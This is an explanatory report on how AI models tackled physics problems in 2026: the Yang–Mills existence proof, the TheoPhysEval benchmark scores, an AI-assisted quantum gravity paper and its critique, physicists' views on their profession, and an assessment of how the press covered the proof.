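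### Why this problem suited AI

虎嗅网 argues that the existence problem had everything AI needed: a written standard of success, a rough approach from the 1980s, and a way to check the answer, using Lean. The site calls the problem the most mathematical corner of physics.

Other recent results fit this pattern, though not all of them were checked in Lean. Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take an expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them, for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. The researchers then showed the model the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong. It replied that the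 mistakes were in the experts' solutions, and after the experts checked their work, its score rose to 49 of the 50. The experts' solutions were less reliable than the model's, but the problems were precise enough to settle which answers were right.

On 17 November Anthropic announced that its model Claude had solved two problems about black holes. The first concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which a model universe full of hot gas suddenly forms a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can study this transition through a quantum theory without gravity, but they did not know whether the corresponding change in that theory was abrupt or gradual. They had set out the necessary calculation in 2003, but nobody had finished it. Several copies of Claude worked through each step independently, compared their answers and found that the change was abrupt. For the second problem, Claude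 adapted a method from the study of sphere packing to find the best possible upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Lean checked that result.

| Problem | Precise question? | Known route? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory | Mostly | A rough one from the 1980s | Lean, plus the committee's tests of the theorem |
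| 50 unpublished physics problems | Yes | Experts had solved them | Experts' answers, which they sometimes had to correct |
| Hawking–Page transition | Yes | Calculation set out in 2003 | Independent recalculation |
| Mass limit for the lightest black hole | Yes | Method adapted from sphere packing | Lean |
| Quantum theory of gravity | No | Several, all disputed | No agreed check |

Having a precise question seems to matter more than having a machine to check the answer, since people or other copies of a model can check a calculation if everyone agrees on what to calculate. But companies choose problems where they can show success, so a list of successes does not show that AI would fail on other problems. The Yang–Mills problem was also less well defined than 虎嗅网 suggests, because five physicists had to strengthen the test theorem before Lean's result settled anything.

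Kagan-Kans quotes Raju as saying, "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." Beyond those calculations are open research questions, which Raju does not think one can use as a test. 虎嗅网 reports that Raju and Netrapalli asked why a model so good at solving problems had not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics.

Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, told an interviewer that nobody can simply hand you a Lean certificate showing that a particular theory is the theory of quantum gravity. He said that most of the work in his field is figuring out what to do, and that by the time he can start calculating, he may have finished 95% of the work.

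Experiments have helped little so far. Physicists would need a collider about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider to observe quantum effects of gravity directly. With the same magnets, the ring's radius grows in proportion to the energy, so it would increase from about 4.3 kilometres to about 450 light years. Physicists have suggested indirect tests, but these have not yet produced a clear result.

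Von Hippel thinks mathematics could still settle some of the arguments. String theorists believe that a single theory unites the different versions of string theory, but their critics don't. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which builds space from discrete pieces, think it can describe a world like ours, while others think the space and time it produces are too crumpled to make sense. A third group hopes that gravity is asymptotically safe, meaning that its couplings approach fixed values at short distances instead of growing without limit. These disputes are about what a theory implies, so someone might prove one side right if the theories had axioms.

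In an earlier post on 4gravitons, von Hippel was more sceptical, writing that solving quantum gravity is "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite". The two views are compatible, because a proof can show what follows from a set of axioms, but Lean cannot choose the axioms, and physicists still have to decide which ones they can accept.

### The gravity paper of 25 November

On the day the committee released its remaining Yang–Mills material, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. The paper showed how hard it is to judge such a theory. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team and developed several of the calculations and proofs with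 GPT-6 Astra, over several months and about 400 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper.

Chandrasekaran starts with a finite region called a causal diamond, which contains every point that lies both in the future of one event and in the past of a later one. Its boundary consists of two light cones. In general relativity, the gravitational field on this boundary must satisfy equations called constraints. Chandrasekaran solves these first, then turns the parts of the field that can still be chosen freely into quantum operators. To describe a larger region, one joins diamonds and sums over the possible quantum states on the boundary they share.

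Earlier attempts to expand quantum gravity in powers of Newton's constant, G, ran into infinities. Chandrasekaran claims that the sums in the new theory are finite as long as one does not expand them. A simple integral, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + Gx)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

For G = 0.01 the answer is about 4.6. But expanding in powers of G before integrating gives a first term equal to the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran reports the same kind of behaviour in a calculation of how pairs of gravitons, the particles of gravity, appear and disappear.

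The paper also derives the standard formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, with a small correction that agrees with an earlier calculation by another method. Finally, Chandrasekaran claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies, including the first quantum corrections.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory of gravity, published a critique the next day. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the paper looks sound. On a light cone the constraints become ordinary differential equations, which one can solve exactly. His objections concern the quantum theory:

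- The constraints can be solved in more than one way, and the choice probably changes the quantum theory. Imposing them after quantization may give yet another theory, and Chandrasekaran does not check.
- The theory should not depend on how one labels points in space and time, a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance. Oppenheim says Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
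- The entropy calculation does not count a black hole's quantum states. It relies on a claim that a region has only finitely many independent states, and the proof of that claim assumes that a certain sum over states is finite, which amounts to assuming the conclusion.
- The derivation of Einstein's equations relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change over time, which Chandrasekaran never constructs.

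In *A pesar de lo que digan Venkatesa Chandrasekaran y GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, Wicho (2026) also says the main criticism is that the proof starts from an unproved assumption.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude models to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare them with the paper. The models found 21. By their count, Chandrasekaran solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail, and the count gives small and large obstacles equal weight. His own objections are better evidence, because any specialist can check them against the paper. Chandrasekaran would dispute at least one of them, since an appendix to the paper is meant to prove that the starting theory satisfies a set of axioms for quantum gravity.

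Much of this disagreement is mathematical, over whether the sum over states is finite and whether anyone can construct the Hamiltonian. Lean could check a proof that settled either question if specialists first agreed on the definitions, as the committee had to do for Yang–Mills theory. Oppenheim overstates the case when he writes that physics has nothing like Lean, but he is right that no program can certify a whole theory of gravity. He expects more false alarms and wants researchers to agree on tests that any candidate theory must pass. He also asks researchers on each approach to publish a list of its unsolved problems, as he has for his own.

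## Joy and fear: what physicists said about their own future

Chandrasekaran's paper was unusually ambitious, but by November many other theorists also worked with AI models every day, and this had changed what they expected for their profession. Their expectations began changing before OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof. In mid-October Suvrat Raju released the test of 50 unpublished physics problems, of which GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one. Kagan-Kans reports that after learning the result, Raju slept badly for a couple of nights out of astonishment, excitement and fear.

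Physicists reacted less emotionally to the proof itself because it confirmed what they already assumed, as an essay that 虎嗅网 carried on 30 November points out. An existence proof is also far from most theorists' daily work, whereas the problems in Raju's test were close to it.

### What the interviewed physicists said

Kagan-Kans spoke to Raju and six other theoretical physicists for an article of 17 November, and all seven said that AI was beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena, one of the most eminent living theorists, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026 and uses them to search the literature and do some calculations. He thinks AI increasingly helps his colleagues with calculations that might once have taken too long. Andreas Karch, of the University of Texas at Austin, keeps AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps alone) running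 24 hours a day, and Matthew Schwartz of Harvard uses agents even more aggressively.

Karch wrote one of the answers in Raju's test that turned out to be wrong. He now has Astra check one of his old papers for mistakes each day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. A comment may not point to a real error, and OpenAI gives Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free. The wrong answers in Raju's test are stronger evidence that Astra can correct experts, because the experts who wrote them agreed that Astra was right.

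Kagan-Kans also mentions a Turkish physicist who wrote on X in October that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. The comparison is hard to interpret because the model may have learned the results from the thesis or from papers based on it.

Raju, Karch, Maldacena and Schwartz are all established professors. In a second essay, dated 4 December, 虎嗅网 says that leading physicists are surprisingly calm while young ones are losing sleep. Raju does not fit this division, since he has a secure job and lost sleep anyway. But young physicists plausibly have more to fear, because they still have to earn a position, and physicists have so far done that largely by calculating.

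### TheoPhysEval

Raju's project began in May, when he gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. Models learn from text on the internet, so a published problem might test only their memory. The model got the answer wrong, but 虎嗅网 reports that it succeeded after a few hints. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli then asked other physicists for similar problems. In September, the leading models could solve about 60% of the still unfinished collection.

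*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished test, whose 50 problems range from fluid flow to black holes. The largest group is quantum field theory, with seven problems. Contributors most often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

One problem concerns a string-shaped black hole in a universe with four dimensions of space and time. It asks for the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops rising. A physicist would solve it in four steps:

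1. Find the earlier paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them on a computer. The equations break down at the end points, so one approximates the solution there with a series. One then guesses a starting value, follows the solution across to the other end, measures how far it misses and improves the guess.
4. Read off the Page time from the solutions.

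This took Raju, who had co-written the earlier paper, about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before AI agents, only a few experts could have solved the problem, and that they would have needed several days.

Physicists often give an answer as a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. The team therefore added specific numbers to such questions, so every answer was a number or a list of numbers that a computer could mark. Each agent worked without human hints and had eight hours for most problems. It tried the set twice, once with web search and once without.

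| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

The costs are at list prices, but the team used GLM through a cheaper subscription. Together the five agents solved 177 problems with web search and 174 without it, even though many depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. GLM did better without web search, mainly because in its run with search it made a sign error at the start of a set of linked problems and carried the error through the rest.

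Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. No agent found the solution, which involved a play on the terms of the question.

The team ran each agent only once under each condition, so the scores are approximate. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The test also does not show that Astra is better than Opus. With web search, Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more, but if the two were equally good, three such differences would all favour the same agent one time in four.

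The problems have two other limits. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a solution leaked. The coordinators also invited people they knew, and problems with a single checkable answer are easier to find in some fields than in others.

Despite these reservations, the test shows that the best agents can do a specialist's calculation quickly and cheaply once someone has decided what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues did not mean it to show more. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result by known methods, and they had told contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it.

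*FrontierPhysics* (2026), released a month later, tests whether agents can carry out a whole research project in theoretical, computational or experimental physics. Physicists, from doctoral students to research scientists, built the tasks from projects they had done themselves. They wanted to avoid giving agents the original publication, as some earlier tests had, because that largely fixes the question and the structure of the solution in advance. Raju's test shares part of this weakness, because a physicist chose every question and knew it had an answer.

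### The rise in theory papers

Physicists also wrote many more papers in 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that submissions to hep-th, the arXiv server's section for high-energy theory, rose by about 30% in the first ten months of the year from the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8%.

AI is the most likely cause of the rise, but a count of papers cannot prove it. The rise cannot be a response to the Yang–Mills proof, because OpenAI announced the proof only five days before the period ended. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 cannot account for most of the rise either, because both came out in September. If AI is responsible, much of the increase must come from earlier, weaker models, and the strongest models may raise the number further.

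The figure also does not mean that physicists learned 30% more. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" by changing the parameters of an old calculation. Many contributors made their test problems the same way. An agent can now do such a calculation for a few dollars. Most of the remaining work falls to the people who check and read the paper.

According to the 30 November essay on 虎嗅网, papers have become easier to read and physicists more guarded about them. Physicists may be more guarded because a model can now write clear prose for someone who does not understand the subject. When authors had to write every page themselves, a clear paper was some evidence that they understood it.

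### How students will learn

虎嗅网 describes calculation as a rite of passage through which young physicists acquired intuition and judgement. With AI doing the calculations, doctoral students worry about their prospects. Raju, who had just seen how well AI did on 50 problems of the kind that supervisors give to beginners, has decided not to take new doctoral students for now. Other supervisors may not do the same.

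A beginner's problem used to teach the student the methods and the literature, and also produce an original result, which might become a first paper and help the student get the next job. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors can still assign such problems as exercises, as long as everyone understands that the result does not matter. Students already learn from textbook problems that thousands have solved before. The original result is harder to replace, because a student gets little credit for a calculation that an agent can do for $2.33.

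The weaker agents' mistakes show what kind of judgement students gained from this work. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the earlier paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. A student who has derived the equations knows where the number of dimensions enters and will probably notice such a mistake, but someone who has only asked a model for the answer may not.

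This is a good reason to keep teaching calculation while models make such mistakes, but it becomes weaker as they improve. Astra got the black-hole problem right and found the errors in the experts' work. If people are no longer the better checkers, the case for training them rests more on choosing problems, a skill physicists often call taste.

Chandra and colleagues think people are still better than agents at choosing problems. In their experience, agents that have to invent a problem concentrate on details a person would find uninteresting. When a problem is too hard, current agents also rarely switch to an easier one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would try to do. The team describes these as impressions that it could not measure and that other researchers may not share.

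If taste comes from years of calculating, physicists cannot give the calculations to AI and keep the taste, and the next generation might lack both skills. But nobody has shown that taste has to come from calculating. Students might also develop it by reading widely, talking to colleagues and seeing which of many AI calculations turn out to be useful. Physicists will not know for several years, until the students who began with these models start choosing their own problems.

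Another worry is that theoretical physics may become expensive. It has always been cheap compared with experiments, which has allowed people at poorer institutions to compete. Raju's whole test cost $116 to run with Astra and web search, but Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to need much more computing. Access to it may then depend on a university's budget or on an AI company's generosity, from which Karch already benefits.

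### What changed between March and November

Physicists had argued about most of this at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in March 2026, where Schwartz was one of the speakers. At about that time he wrote an essay for Anthropic's website, *vibe physics*, about a paper he had produced with AI. He wrote that the paper might be the most important of his career, for its method rather than its physics, and added, "There is no going back."

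The Harvard professor thought the profession had changed for good. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after him in a personal capacity, disagreed strongly. Physics World quotes Ginsberg as saying that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and is, "at least so far, 100% our domain". He also argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, whereas physicists do their best work when they depart from it.

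Schwartz and Ginsberg agreed more than this exchange suggests. According to APS News (2026), Schwartz told the meeting that taste would be a key scientific skill. That is much the same as the ability to ask good questions, which Ginsberg mentioned. They disagreed mainly about how far AI had already moved into physicists' work.

Other speakers at the summit treated AI as a tool that needed supervision. One compared it to the programming languages Python and C++, saying that they had not put scientists "out of the trade" and that researchers still take responsibility for the output. Rachel Burley, the society's chief publications officer, said it was critical to have a "human in the loop".

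By November, Schwartz was winning the argument about calculation. The best agents had matched world experts on the experts' own problems, and in a few cases had corrected the experts. A person still has to take responsibility for a paper, but in Karch's daily routine the AI now checks the physicist, which is the reverse of what the speakers had in mind in March.

Ginsberg's point about consensus is harder to judge. Astra refused to accept the experts' wrong answers, which suggests that a model can do more than repeat what most people think. But finding a slip in a colleague's calculation is much easier than rejecting an assumption that the whole field shares, and none of the 50 problems required Astra to reject one. Chandra and colleagues' impressions support Ginsberg on the choice of questions, though they made no claim about future models.

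Physicists had also begun to make practical decisions. Besides Raju's pause on doctoral students, the American Physical Society was preparing a policy statement on AI. Sarah Demers, chair of Yale's physics department, leads that work. She thinks language models could both help and harm the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Chandra and colleagues want physicists to discuss teaching and research before AI seriously disrupts them, and cite the discussion mathematicians were already having, including the Fields medallists' letter of September.

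### How long physicists expect to be needed

Some physicists and AI researchers were already making forecasts before the summit. Jared Kaplan, who left theoretical physics and co-founded Anthropic, had told Quanta Magazine that AI might soon replace theorists. Matt von Hippel replied in February on 4gravitons, in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026). He said he had no special insight into whether AI was close to writing papers as good as the top physicists', or whether Kaplan was promoting his company.

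The post's title makes the point that universities and governments decide how many theorists have jobs, and the later test results do not affect this. A university may keep a theorist to teach even if a model does better research, and a government looking for savings may cut jobs long before any model can do the work.

The 30 November essay on 虎嗅网 puts physics about six to twelve months behind mathematics. This assumes that physics will follow the same path. Kagan-Kans doubts that it will, because experiments tie physics to the real world and its deepest questions are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help with them. A lag of a year is a reasonable guess for calculations, but it has little basis for theories that need experimental tests, because a better AI model does not make detectors faster to build.

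The hopeful expect the profession to survive in a different form. Chandra and colleagues suggest that physicists, once told to "shut up and calculate" (to use quantum theory without worrying about what it means), may now need to "stop and think". Kagan-Kans similarly raises the possibility that AI will let physicists return for a while to older, more conceptual ways of working. 虎嗅网 mentions work in large teams and thought experiments like Einstein's.

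Georgescu (2026), in *The Invariants of Physics Research*, names four things that still make a physicist: free play, deep craft, social interaction and the search for questions. All of them depend on experience, a community and time, which she considers hard to formalise or automate. Her list is a useful reply to anyone who thinks physics consists of solving set problems. But students used to acquire deep craft through long calculations, so her hope for it depends on finding another way to teach it.

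She also argues that the pursuit of understanding matters as much as its results. The essay of 30 November, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also carried, imagines an AI system, one that people can no longer quite follow, writing a beautiful theory of quantum gravity that fits everything known about the universe. It reports that physicists are clearly divided over whether they would give up doing physics themselves in return for such answers.

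## How newspapers and magazines told the story

The general public learned about the Yang–Mills proof from short news reports, which often presented it as the last of three results from OpenAI. Depending on the publication, the story was about the company's success, a great Chinese physicist, a secret document or a machine that nobody understood.

It is only fair to judge each report by what journalists could know when it appeared. On 27 October, they could know that OpenAI claimed to have proved existence but not the mass gap, that five physicists under David Gross would examine the proof, and that nobody else outside the company could read it. The committee's verdict followed on 10 November and the rest of the material on 25 November.

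### Third of three

Early on 27 October, 杨 reported "three major scientific breakthroughs" for the Chinese technology site DoNews. 杨 thought they showed that AI could discover and prove complex theories on its own, not just answer questions and assist researchers. But 杨 ended the report's summary by warning that other scientists had to confirm the results.

According to 杨, the results in mathematics and computer science had passed Lean, while experts including a Nobel laureate were reviewing the physics. The Dutch site WATTBA (2026), in *OpenAI: eigen AI kraakte drie grote vraagstukken*, likewise reported that a checking program had gone through "part" of the proofs. Both articles give the impression that the physics proof had not been through Lean. But OpenAI had reported a finished Lean check for all three results, though outsiders could not yet rerun the physics check.

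The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying a report from the news agency RBC-Ukraine that evening, gave the physics the least space. The headline of *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) can mean that AI had cracked a hypothesis from 1991 or that it had broken one. The hypothesis is the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved. The article's two sentences on the physics mention quantum chromodynamics (QCD) and an outside group that would soon write its own analysis, but not Yang–Mills theory, the prize or Gross.

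InternetUA also made the more serious mistake of not mentioning that the physics proof was unavailable. It praised OpenAI for choosing an open strategy and putting its written and formal proofs online. OpenAI had done this for the mathematics, but a reader would naturally assume that everything was public. Moon's summary for Engadget could mislead in the same way, because it credits OpenAI with having "released" new results in physics when the company had released only a description.

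The physics probably came last because reporters could find nobody outside OpenAI and the committee who had read the proof.

The Shanghai news site The Paper published a short but accurate report by 张. It covered OpenAI's wider claims and called the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory a key part of the prize problem. 张 gave the dates, named Gross and reported that his group had advised OpenAI not to publish yet. The headline mentioned the Kakeya conjecture and Yang–Mills theory, but the Chinese site ScienceNet cut both names when it reprinted the article, leaving "three new discoveries".

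张 did not say that the mass gap was still open, and general readers, unlike physicists, could not infer it from the words "key part".

The international site Vocemundi made the lack of verification its main point. Its AI editor, Vera, named all five physicists and pointed out that OpenAI was the only source for the scientific claims. But the article described the physics as an existence proof for quantum field theories, including QCD, which was one of OpenAI's boldest claims. It never mentioned Yang–Mills theory, so readers did not learn about the claim that the committee confirmed two weeks later.

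Two other AI models, Claude and Kimi, reviewed the article before publication. They examined 34 of its claims and found good support for 32. Vocemundi excluded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the review because the story concerned OpenAI. Gross's committee, by contrast, used OpenAI's Astra to study the Lean code. Claude and Kimi could compare the article only with two news reports, so they were well placed to catch misquotations but not to notice a subject the article had missed.

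### Yang's regret

The column by 字母榜, also from 27 October, is mostly about Chen Ning Yang. Its title asks whether OpenAI has made up for his regret, and most of its quotations come from the 2019 interview. It describes OpenAI as having answered a question on his behalf, 72 years after he and Mills published their theory.

The column explains that theory better than most news reports do. Its explanation starts with an imaginary clock at every point of space and time. If every city sets its own time, a traveller who leaves Beijing on Beijing time will find that the clocks in Japan disagree. Yang's idea was that the laws of physics should still hold however the clock at each place is set. This requires a field that accounts for the differences between neighbouring clocks. The field turns a particle's clock hand as the particle moves, and this turning acts on the particle as a force. In Yang–Mills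 theory, the hand can turn in several directions, not just round a dial.

The column explains the question of existence by comparing the theory to a vending machine. Physicists put in a coin, press a button and get a number that agrees with experiment. They have never opened the machine, so they cannot rule out that someone inside is handing out the goods. In this analogy, proving that the theory exists requires building the mechanism.

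字母榜 says that the machine's numbers are right to ten decimal places. This is true of the best tests of electromagnetism, but calculations with the strong force are much less precise. Physicists often consider an accuracy of about one per cent good there.

A larger problem with the story of Yang's regret is that 字母榜 credits OpenAI with repairing a different flaw in the 1954 theory from the one Wolfgang Pauli raised. When Yang gave a talk in Princeton in February 1954, Pauli asked what mass the theory's particles had, and Yang could not answer. The column counts the massless charged particles as a flaw but considers it solved, because physicists discovered in the 1960s how the Higgs field can give such particles mass. It credits OpenAI with repairing a second flaw, the lack of an exact mathematical definition.

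The Higgs field is the answer to Pauli's question for the weak force, but Yang and Mills had the strong force in mind, and gluons get no mass from the Higgs field. For the strong force, the answer lies in the mass gap, the half of the prize problem that OpenAI left open. The column later explains the gap correctly, comparing it to the lowest note of a drum, but doesn't connect it to the question that had embarrassed Yang.

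The column covered earlier work better than the other early reports did. It introduces Tadeusz Bałaban and compares his method to shrinking a blurred photograph until the outlines become clear. According to the column, OpenAI said the model finished the part he had left, going from a finite volume to an infinite one. This is some evidence that the uncredited work the committee later complained about was Bałaban's, but 张 summarised the same announcement without mentioning him, so the columnist may have added the name. Even if OpenAI did name him in October, that would not replace proper citations in the proof.

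字母榜 was also the most sceptical of the early writers. The column notes that OpenAI's result leaves out gravity, which Yang had considered the most important open problem, and that nobody had yet published or verified the proof, and concludes that it is therefore polite to say OpenAI had proved only half.

### A secret in instalments

The French site Numerama focused on who could read the proof. On 27 October, it reported in a headline that OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the greatest mysteries in physics but was keeping the proof secret. In the text promoting the article, *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, Lausson (2026) listed the only humans allowed to read the proof: a Nobel laureate, the author of the problem statement and three other eminent scientists.

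The list leaves out OpenAI's own staff and the problem statement's other author, Edward Witten, who could not read the proof. "Enigma of physics" also fits the mass gap better than the theory's existence, which few physicists had doubted. The promotional text is more exact than the headline, because it says OpenAI claims to have solved the first part of a million-dollar problem.

In October, Numerama attributed the secrecy to OpenAI. Lausson again called the proof secret in two November headlines, one about the pressure from mathematicians and the other about the coming release, but this time attributed the secrecy to the physicists. Both versions are partly right.

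### Confirmed, or beyond comprehension

After the verdict, reporters had a definite result and the committee's account of what the proof did not cover. Two Russian publications reported it on 12 November with nearly opposite headlines. The science and technology magazine Computerra (2026) titled its article *Эксперты подтвердили доказательство OpenAI по теории Янга-Миллса* ("Experts confirmed OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory") and noted in its summary that the second part of the problem was unsolved. SecurityLab announced in its headline that OpenAI's neural network had stumped physicists, and added below it that nobody could fully make sense of the proof.

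Each headline is true but incomplete. The experts confirmed the theorem, so "stumped" is the more misleading word because it suggests that they failed.

SecurityLab's article is much more careful than its headline. It distinguishes existence from the mass gap and the pure theory from QCD, and it explains why Lean cannot check whether a definition fits the physics. It also links to the committee's own files and to Scientific American's report, which gave readers sources other than OpenAI. The article quotes no individual physicist. It describes the situation as unusual in science, because a computer has confirmed the proof but people still have to reconstruct its logic and find out which ideas are new.

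Three days later, the AI news outlet 新智元 included the same admission in a much bigger story. Its article, carried by 凤凰网 as *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), pictures an endless examination hall where 10,000 copies of one AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Yang–Mills theory appears as a second exam paper, handed in half finished, whose graders did not dare to say they fully understood it.

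Comparing the committee to a teacher who passes an answer without understanding it is memorable but unfair. A teacher who did that would be doing the job badly, but Gross's group could rely on Lean to check the proof's steps.

After covering the examination, 凤凰网 reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030 at the latest and possibly in 2027. Patel based his forecast on the Navier–Stokes result, and the half-finished paper mainly adds to the impression that AI is advancing quickly. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told another podcast that the new model had kept him awake for two nights, and that he was delighted but also sadder than he had expected.

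Navier–Stokes made a better story partly because OpenAI had supplied many details about that proof, but little more than dates for Yang–Mills theory. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and Altman put the cost at around $10 million. GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to check the proof in Lean.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It then tried a model that was still in training on each of the unsolved problems, and moved all the agents to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. The agents finished that work on 5 September. The model's proof for pure Yang–Mills theory is dated 9 September, so OpenAI may have begun or resumed work on that problem as part of the same campaign, in which case the proof took days. 凤凰网 does not make this connection.

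### After the full release

By late November, the press usually covered the proof as part of a larger story about AI and science. In interviews of 17 November, Kagan-Kans asked what was left for theoretical physicists to do, and the Chinese essays on 虎嗅网 discussed the same question.

In Taiwan, 陳 (2026), *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, published by Yam News on 29 November, counted two and a half of the seven Millennium problems as solved: the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and half of Yang–Mills. The headline says that AI "claims" to have solved them, which is more cautious than the article. 陳 reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, and that Gross's group had accepted the existence proof.

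陳 makes clear that the mass gap is still open and that the Clay institute will pay only for a solution to both parts of the problem. The article gets some details wrong. It dates the verdict to 9 November, but that was the day the committee announced that it was about to publish. It says OpenAI chose all five physicists, but Gross assembled the group. It also says the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished, though the committee had put it online four days earlier.

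The last mistake suggests that the full release attracted less attention than the verdict had. "Five experts accept the proof" makes a simpler headline than a very long document that nobody has assessed. 虎嗅网 did report on the release, but only in December.

On 1 December SecurityLab published an explainer by Antipov, who had also written its report of 12 November. The headline no longer mentions a machine that stumped physicists and instead offers a simple explanation of what OpenAI proved. Antipov opens with the mass of the human body, then explains why nobody can pull a quark out of a proton. The article compares gluon fields to streams of liquid that swirl and change course when they meet. When a quark and an antiquark are pulled apart, the field between them stretches like a string and stores energy until there is enough to create a new pair.

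This is good physics, and Antipov makes clear that the string breaks in the real world, where quarks exist. The committee had checked only the pure theory. That theory has no quarks to create, so the string between two fixed quark-like charges would keep stretching. The explainer's most vivid example is therefore about QCD, and OpenAI's proof for QCD had not yet been assessed.

### Accuracy on five points

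The table compares six of these articles. In October there were no verified claims to separate from unverified ones, so an article did well on the second point if it said that nothing had been verified.

| Article | Existence and mass gap kept apart? | Checked and unassessed claims kept apart? | Who checks the proof? | Delayed release? | Earlier work on the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 字母榜, 27 October | Yes | Yes, nothing verified | Outside experts, unnamed | Yes | Yes, Bałaban |
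| 张, 27 October | Partly | Yes, nothing verified | Gross's group | Yes | No |
| Vera, 27 October | No | Yes, nothing verified | All five named | Yes | No |
| InternetUA, 27 October | No | No | An outside group, unnamed | No | No |
| SecurityLab, 12 November | Yes | Yes | Gross's group | Yes | Unnamed earlier attempts |
| 陳, 29 November | Yes | Mentions only the checked claim | Gross's group | Yes, but out of date | No |

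The omissions of 27 October were avoidable, since 字母榜 described the mass gap correctly that afternoon from the same announcement. Length explains some of them, because a report on three discoveries may have to drop a distinction that a column about one theory has room for. The blanket warning that all three results awaited verification was also too crude. It mattered most for the physics result, which nobody outside OpenAI could test, whereas anyone could already run the Lean code for the other two.

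After 10 November, reports were more accurate about how much of the problem had been solved. SecurityLab, Computerra and 陳 all told readers that part of it was still open. Journalists still had difficulty distinguishing the pure theory from QCD. 陳 avoids confusing the two by leaving QCD out, so the reader never learns that OpenAI had claimed much more than the committee confirmed.

The coverage is weakest at crediting earlier researchers. Only 字母榜 names anyone who had worked on constructing the theory before OpenAI's model did. SecurityLab says only that earlier attempts ran into serious difficulties in going from the lattice to continuous space. 陳's tally appeared four days after the committee publicly complained about the missing credits, but it does not mention the complaint.
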